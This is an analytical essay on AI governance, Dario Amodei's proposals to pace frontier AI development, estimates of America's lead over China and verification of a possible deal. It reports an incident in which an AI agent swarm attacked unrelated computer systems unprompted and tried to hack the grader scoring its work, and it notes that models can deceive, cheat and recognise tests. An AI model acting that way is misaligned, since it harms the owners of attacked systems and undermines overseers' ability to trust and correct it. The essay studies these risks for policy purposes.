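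Foreign governments could read this as evidence for or against democratic AI governance. A Chinese company that refused the army's terms would be very unlikely to win a lawsuit against the defence minister in any court. But the limits in dispute were terms that a company wanted in a contract, not laws that Congress had passed, so they disappear if the next supplier doesn't insist on them. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days of Anthropic's refusal.

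### Control by a few companies

The entente strategy would also make a few companies more powerful. Amodei lists AI companies, after governments, among the actors that might abuse AI to gain power, though he admits this is awkward for the head of an AI company to say. These companies run large data centres, train the best models, know most about using them, and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people. He writes that a company could use its products to "brainwash" its customers. He thinks ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders, probably isn't enough to control these companies.

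A small version of this has already happened. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the answers were so strange. A subtler change, such as a slight preference for one candidate, would be much harder to spot.

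Amodei suggests that companies publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let one person use huge amounts of compute without accountability, and not to use their products for propaganda. These promises would be useful, but a company could break them as easily as any other voluntary commitment. He also says the relationship between AI companies and government "must have limits and boundaries". His 2024 strategy depends on close cooperation between the two, which would give each more influence over the other. Citizens may have more to fear from companies and government agreeing than from disputes like the one with the Pentagon.

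### Can democracies correct their own abuses?

Defenders of a democratic lead can argue that courts, elections and a free press make abuse easier to discover and stop, without claiming that democracies behave well. There is good evidence for this. From 2006, a secret American court approved orders that let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' phone calls. Newspapers revealed the programme in June 2013 after Edward Snowden, a contractor, leaked documents about it. An appeals court found it unlawful in May 2015, and Congress ended it a month later. In 2019, journalists also published leaked Chinese government papers about the Xinjiang camps, but no Chinese court or election could force the government to answer for the camps.

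The correction took nine years, seven of them in secret, and it started only because one insider was willing to go to prison. AI could make such a correction less likely, because a government that needs fewer people to run its surveillance has fewer who might refuse or leak. Courts are also slow compared with AI development. Several new generations of models appeared in the nearly six months between the designation and Judge Lin's ruling. The advantage over China is real, but writing limits into law before anyone builds the system would be safer than relying on stopping it afterwards.

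These protections also mostly cover a country's own citizens. Anthropic's red line was against mass surveillance of Americans. American law lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' messages from American companies with far fewer restrictions than Americans' messages. A minister in Brazil or Indonesia can't vote in American elections, so they may not find much comfort in the claim that Americans can correct their government's abuses.

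Democracies can extend some protection to foreigners when enough money is at stake. After the European court ruling of 2020, Joe Biden created a review court in 2022 where Europeans could challenge American surveillance of their data, and the EU approved a new data agreement the next year. But Biden created the court by executive order, so a later president could abolish it. In January 2025 Trump removed the Democratic members of an independent board that helps oversee the arrangement.

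## Slowing down without giving up the lead

Dario Amodei had argued for two years that democracies should get further ahead in AI. On 12 September 2026 he published an essay asking AI companies, including his own, to improve their models more slowly. He still wanted America to lead, but he proposed using part of that lead to work on safety.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In June, Amodei was still complaining that governments moved too slowly. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* compared political institutions to Treebeard, the ancient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. By September he thought AI itself was moving too fast, and his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons.

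One is recursive self-improvement. He writes that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were doing more of the work of building their successors. Left unchecked, this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. The speedup has some outside support. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

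His other reason is the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident. A swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, without being asked to. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack into the "grader" scoring its work. The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. But Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. The incident is good evidence that agents can go wrong in this way, but the timeline is his own guess. Readers will be able to check it between March and September 2027.

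Amodei was also under pressure. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mok (2026) reproduces the post, which had 172 million views, in *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. Amodei's essay came out four days after the post. But leading figures from all the major AI developers had already asked the US government on 28 July to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI*.

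People have proposed slowing AI since 2023, but Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. In his view, studying the alignment of those early models would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Models can now deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers have something to study. He believes "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

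That is longer than most estimates of America's lead, which is a problem for someone who wants to keep it.

### Three steps and a limit

Amodei's plan has three steps, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether the company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents and help to assess the training process as well as the finished model.
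2. **Coordination among democracies.** Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Antitrust law usually forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

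Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and the White House Accord later recommended something similar for the industry. Anthropic can't take the other two steps alone.

Amodei wants any slowdown by American companies to be "limited by the lead" they hold over authoritarian countries, chiefly China (quoted in Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). If the companies slow down by more than that, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

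To loosen this limit, Amodei also wants to slow China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against smuggling and Chinese companies' use of foreign data centres. He also wants better security at American laboratories and action against unauthorised distillation. He believes these measures could widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

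So he is asking for American companies to slow down by choice and under supervision, and for China to slow down because it can't get the chips.

Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, recalls that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the first kind within hours, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang dissented. Agreeing committed them to little, since the essay set no numbers.

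### The numbers arrive in November

The numbers came on 30 November, in Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes a federal law with five elements, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block both releases and internal training.
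- Embedded evaluators become compulsory.
- A speed limit prevents what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors without any human intervention or understanding.
- Companies can't train or deploy models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match.

This is tougher than Anthropic's draft bill that leaked in October, which would have required the government to go to court to block a model. Amodei now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits.

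The newest idea, the speed limit, would require a company that finishes a significantly more capable model to wait before using it to improve future ones. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen. He has introduced a 14-day wait at Anthropic as an experiment, during which the company can still use the new model for safety and security work.

Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers, the filters that detect misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay and that he will extend it if he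 isn't satisfied by January.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that "a six-week delay is very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The remark is about American competitors, which probably also explains the difference between 14 days and 60. A company that waited three months while OpenAI and Google didn't could lose its place at the frontier long before any Chinese laboratory caught up. The day before the essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest jump in its Gemini models.

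In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures gain. He used a computer model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, and looked at two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
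|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day wait, for every company and every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2 to 3 days | 2 to 3 days |

(For the pretraining delay, Lifland gives one figure for "dangerous capabilities" in general.)

These are medians from very wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the last row is a little too low. But the pattern makes sense. Researchers keep working during a pretraining delay, so most of the six weeks isn't lost. A waiting period loses more time because it recurs with every new model, at the point where the new model would have helped most. The measure that Amodei called very substantial may be the least important of the three for safety, except that Anthropic is using the time to protect its models from theft.

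### How much delay a lead can pay for

Suppose America is *L* months ahead and China keeps its current pace. If American companies stopped completely, the lead would last *L* months, and at half speed it would last twice as long. The table applies this to some published estimates of the lead. The last column subtracts the 3.5 to 5 months by which Lifland expects a 60 to 90 day rule to shorten the lead by the time AI can do most white-collar work.

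| Estimated lead | Gone after a full stop of | Gone at half speed after | Left after a 60 to 90 day rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 months (Artificial Analysis index) | 1.4 months | 2.8 months | China leads by 2.1 to 3.6 months |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's smallest gap) | 4 months | 8 months | Between half a month ahead and one month behind |
| 7 months (Epoch AI's average) | 7 months | 14 months | 2 to 3.5 months |
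| 8 months (CAISI) | 8 months | 16 months | 3 to 4.5 months |
| 11 months (forecast for Mythos Preview) | 11 months | 22 months | 6 to 7.5 months |

Whether America could adopt Amodei's proposed 60 to 90 day rule and stay ahead depends on Bauschard's question of what counts as a lead. By one index the delay would be longer than America's lead, while by another the lead is at least twice as long as the delay. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. By that estimate, America could adopt the rule and stay ahead, though it would give up a large part of its lead.

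With a seven-month lead, America would end up 5 to 17 months behind if it took the "extra year or two." To make up the difference, Amodei needs either chip controls that slow China down or an agreement under which China slows down too, and he can't bring about either one himself.

There is a more favourable way to do the sum. The calculation so far assumes that without a slowdown both countries move at the same speed. If AI makes American research twice as fast, as METR's finding roughly suggests for Anthropic, and does nothing for China, American companies could work at half speed and keep exactly the lead they have. More generally, if America can move at speed *v* and China at speed *u*, America can give up a share of its speed equal to

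1 − *u*/*v*

without losing any ground. But Chinese laboratories use AI in their research as well. If it makes them one and a half times as fast, the share America can give up falls from a half to a quarter. The gap in released models hasn't obviously been growing either, so any advantage in speed was probably small until recently.

Copying makes the budget smaller. Published estimates of *L* already reflect whatever distillation and theft took place in the past, but either could get quicker. Suppose China can reproduce an American model *c* months after its developer finishes it, and America wants to keep a reserve of *R* months. The delay it can afford is then

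min(*L*, *c*) − *R*

If America is seven months ahead of China and wants to keep a two-month lead, it can slow down by five months. If China learns to distil each new American model within three months, America can slow down by only one. If spies steal a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on the day it is finished, America has no room to slow down.

So a company that wants to slow down safely should improve its security first. That fits what Anthropic has done with its delay. The pause in general release also helps, because outsiders can't distil a model they can't use. Shultz objects that distillation is a commercial concern for Amodei, not a threat to national security. It is a commercial concern, but by this arithmetic it also reduces the time available for safety, whatever Amodei's motives.

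The more Chinese progress depends on copying American models, the less dangerous an American slowdown would be. A laboratory can't copy a model that nobody has built, so a rival that depends on copying will slow down when American companies do. It could catch up fairly quickly, but would then find it much harder to take the lead.

### A gift to China or a Cold War script

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, written for the British website UnHerd, Leavy (2026) agrees with Trump that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy argues that a country can win either by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first, and that Amodei's plan threatens both. China is already ahead on open models. People downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months, and much of the developing world is starting to build on Chinese AI. Inspections, tests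 before release and the withdrawal of faulty models all depend on someone staying in charge, which isn't possible once anyone can download the weights.

That is a real drawback, but a limited one. The law Amodei outlined in November would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so American companies could still release open models that are somewhat behind it. An open model doesn't have to be the best to compete with Qwen in Nairobi. Leavy's point about superintelligence depends on the size of the lead, because Amodei's plan is to end the slowdown before China takes the lead. If the true lead is six weeks, Leavy is right that the United States can't give any of it up.

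Chinese officials and state media saw the same essay as an attack. The commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". According to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026), the state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", and foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and vicious competition would disrupt global AI governance.

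Chinese experts had more specific complaints. In People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang said Amodei contradicts himself by saying that pacing needs China's cooperation while trying to slow China and widen the lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with cheap Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, who runs a robotics research group in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that a company whose technology will supposedly decide the future of civilisation becomes "strategic infrastructure", which raises its value.

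Xiang's complaint is a good one, even though state media chose these experts and the commerce ministry responded to a businessman's essay as if it were American policy. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society made the same point more neutrally to the Associated Press. If Washington wants China to cooperate on safety while denying it computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

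The Cold War superpowers signed arms treaties while restricting trade with each other, and Amodei could cite that precedent in reply. But in his plan the chip controls stay whatever China does. China would be asked to slow down voluntarily and would get no chips for agreeing.

Leavy thinks the plan hands China the lead, and the commerce ministry thinks it takes away China's chance of one, so they can't both be entirely right. Leavy is objecting to the voluntary slowdown, and the ministry to the export controls. Leavy's objection would be much stronger if Washington adopted only the slowdown. If it adopted only the export controls, there would be no pacing, and the Chinese complaint would be hard to answer. A government that likes chip controls and dislikes regulation could easily end up with only the controls.

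### Who should set the pace?

David Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, agrees with Amodei about the danger but thinks he is the wrong person to deal with it. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and financial interests can't be reconciled, and that the AI industry can't be relied on to restrain itself. As evidence, he notes that Amodei was very worried about AI but not enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering, which went ahead in November.

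Karpf also objects to the comparison between METR and the supervisors who work inside banks. Banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. METR can publish a critical report, but it can't fine Anthropic or stop a training run.

The November essay answers much of Karpf's criticism. Amodei now wants the law to require evaluators and let the government block a model, which would supply the force Karpf found missing if Congress passed it. Until then, the company decides how long to wait, when the waiting period applies and whether the experiment continues. Anthropic chose 14 days for itself but recommends 60 to 90 for everyone, and the difference roughly measures the problem Karpf raised.

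Shultz extends the complaint to foreign policy. He is glad that Amodei got rival executives talking and supports embedded evaluators, but thinks the founder of a technology company should not recommend policy towards China, particularly when doing so inflames relations with the country America most needs to work with. He also says Amodei offers no evidence that people in China are unconcerned about losing control of AI. There is some evidence that they are concerned, including a recent article by the head of China's Ministry of State Security calling for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, though the ministry may be concerned mostly with threats to the regime.

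### People who want it to stop

Many critics think the plan asks for far too little. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has written about AI risk for years, belongs to a group that wants AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. After the first essay, he compared AI development to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. He thought Amodei was proposing to slow down to 50 when he ought to stop the car. After the second essay, Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the proposed speed from 50 to 85.

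He calculates that if six more generations of Claude lead to an AI that Anthropic can't control, six waits of 14 days would delay the disaster by 84 days. This is generous to Anthropic, since it assumes no progress happens during the waits. Lifland's model gives a delay of only about four weeks.

Häggström also objects that Amodei won't adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same. Häggström thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay it. Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. If Anthropic alone stopped, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and the world would lose whatever good influence Anthropic has on them. Anthropic's critics and its founders will probably never agree on how much influence that is.

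Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, doubts that it is enough. Amodei describes his strategy as a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's safety practices attract staff and customers until competitors copy them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages competitors to copy that too. He thinks the trade-off would be worthwhile only if Anthropic's safety practices were good enough, and he finds them "still woefully inadequate". But he agrees with much of the proposed law. He supports leaving states free to regulate frontier AI, keeping companies liable for harm, and passing three chip bills that Amodei wants. He also agrees that America has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions.

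Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety needs. Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would have America resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

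That fallback is close to Amodei's main plan. Both men would then limit the slowdown to the length of the lead, and both would try to slow China. They differ over what to try first because they disagree about how many months alignment needs. A lead could provide six months, but only an agreement could provide sixty.

### Talking to Beijing

The next chance for an agreement came within two weeks of the first essay, when Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, had urged both governments to use their September dialogue to share their worries about losing control of AI and to start discussing the speed of its development. It did not expect a treaty but thought that not trying would be more foolish than trying.

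Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Amodei applauded the channel in a footnote to his second essay. Trump later rejected joint work with China on AI safety. The two governments were due to hold an exchange in November, but as of early December it wasn't clear whether they had.

The incident channel could be useful even without joint work. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, nine years before their first agreement to limit nuclear missiles. If a swarm like the one in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, it would look to Beijing like an attack by the US government. A quick and believable explanation might prevent retaliation. But the channel doesn't slow anyone down, and it depends on each side being willing to admit an embarrassing accident to its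 main rival.

Trust is scarce among AI developers as well as governments. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu, who expects AI to match his own work within six months to a year. He continues anyway because he thinks other companies would build the same models if he stopped: "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too." He especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI, and an engineer at Anthropic could give nearly the same reasons for competing with DeepSeek.

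Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, identify what may be the largest obstacle, which is that China won't sign an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. They want Washington to be ready to threaten to severely restrict trade to bring China to a mutual deal. Such a threat works as a bargaining tool only if China can avoid the restrictions by agreeing. Amodei sees a different purpose for restrictions and wants to maintain export controls while the talks go on.

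An equal slowdown would favour America by lengthening its lead in time. If both countries worked at half speed, the difference between their models would stay the same, but China would need 14 months instead of seven to reach America's current level.

### What a deal could check

Before anyone can verify a slowdown, the two sides must decide what to slow. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that "no one knows what that means". He expects governments to try pacing fairly soon anyway, and fears they will adopt a bad version if nobody has prepared a good one. An agreement could limit at least three things, and the choice affects who benefits.

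| What both sides limit | What happens to the American lead | How hard it is to check |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, for example with equal waiting periods | It lasts longer | Very hard, because inspectors must see how each laboratory uses its newest model |
| Capability, with nobody going above an agreed level | China can catch up to that level | Hard, because laboratories can hide models and models can recognise tests |
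| Compute for AI research, with the same cap for both | America gives up more, since it has about seven times as much | Easier at large sites, but research looks much like ordinary use from outside |

Amodei's fifth principle relies mainly on capability thresholds, while Lifland prefers caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Compute caps would be easier to verify in an agreement with China, because inspectors can count chips but nobody has a reliable way to measure capability. The two governments wouldn't have to accept the same cap. Proportional caps would preserve America's lead, while identical caps would reduce it, and most of the bargaining would probably be about where to settle between the two.

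Satellite photographs can already be used to find the largest data centres, but not to measure them precisely. Epoch AI's high estimate for Huawei's Horinger site was about four times its low estimate. Inspectors on the ground could narrow that range considerably. Hidden chips are a harder problem, because smugglers have already taken large numbers into China, and a government that can't trace chips on the way in will struggle to inspect them afterwards. A small hidden stock probably couldn't train a frontier model on its own, but it could support a good deal of research.

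Checking what the chips are doing is less feasible. Engineers have proposed chips that keep a tamper-proof record of their computations, so that an inspector could tell a huge training run from millions of ordinary chatbot conversations. Neither country would accept such records from hardware it didn't trust, and most of the chips that matter are already installed without this feature.

Inspectors inside laboratories would learn the most. One precedent is the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, under which American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, and each group monitored what left the factory. An AI laboratory is harder to inspect safely because its most valuable product fits on a few hard drives. A foreign inspector with enough access to see how a company uses its newest model may have enough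 access to help steal it, and the theft would erase the lead. Neutral inspectors might help, but both governments would have to agree on who counts as neutral.

Verification doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose both countries promise to work at half speed, but one works at full speed and the other takes three months to notice. The cheater gains a month and a half of progress. In general, a cheater gains *sm* months, where *s* is the fraction by which both sides agreed to reduce their speed and *m* is the number of months it takes to detect cheating. America could lose a month and a half from a seven-month lead and still be ahead, so it can accept a less reliable system than a country with no lead could. China would have more reason to insist on strict checks, because every month America gained by cheating would put China further behind.

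Congress could make embedded evaluators and waiting periods compulsory without a treaty. American companies and inspectors would then learn which checks work, what they cost and how companies try to get around them. China already has officials who review AI services before public release, and they could begin similar work inside Chinese laboratories. Both governments would know a lot more about what to ask of each other, though neither would be verifying the other yet.
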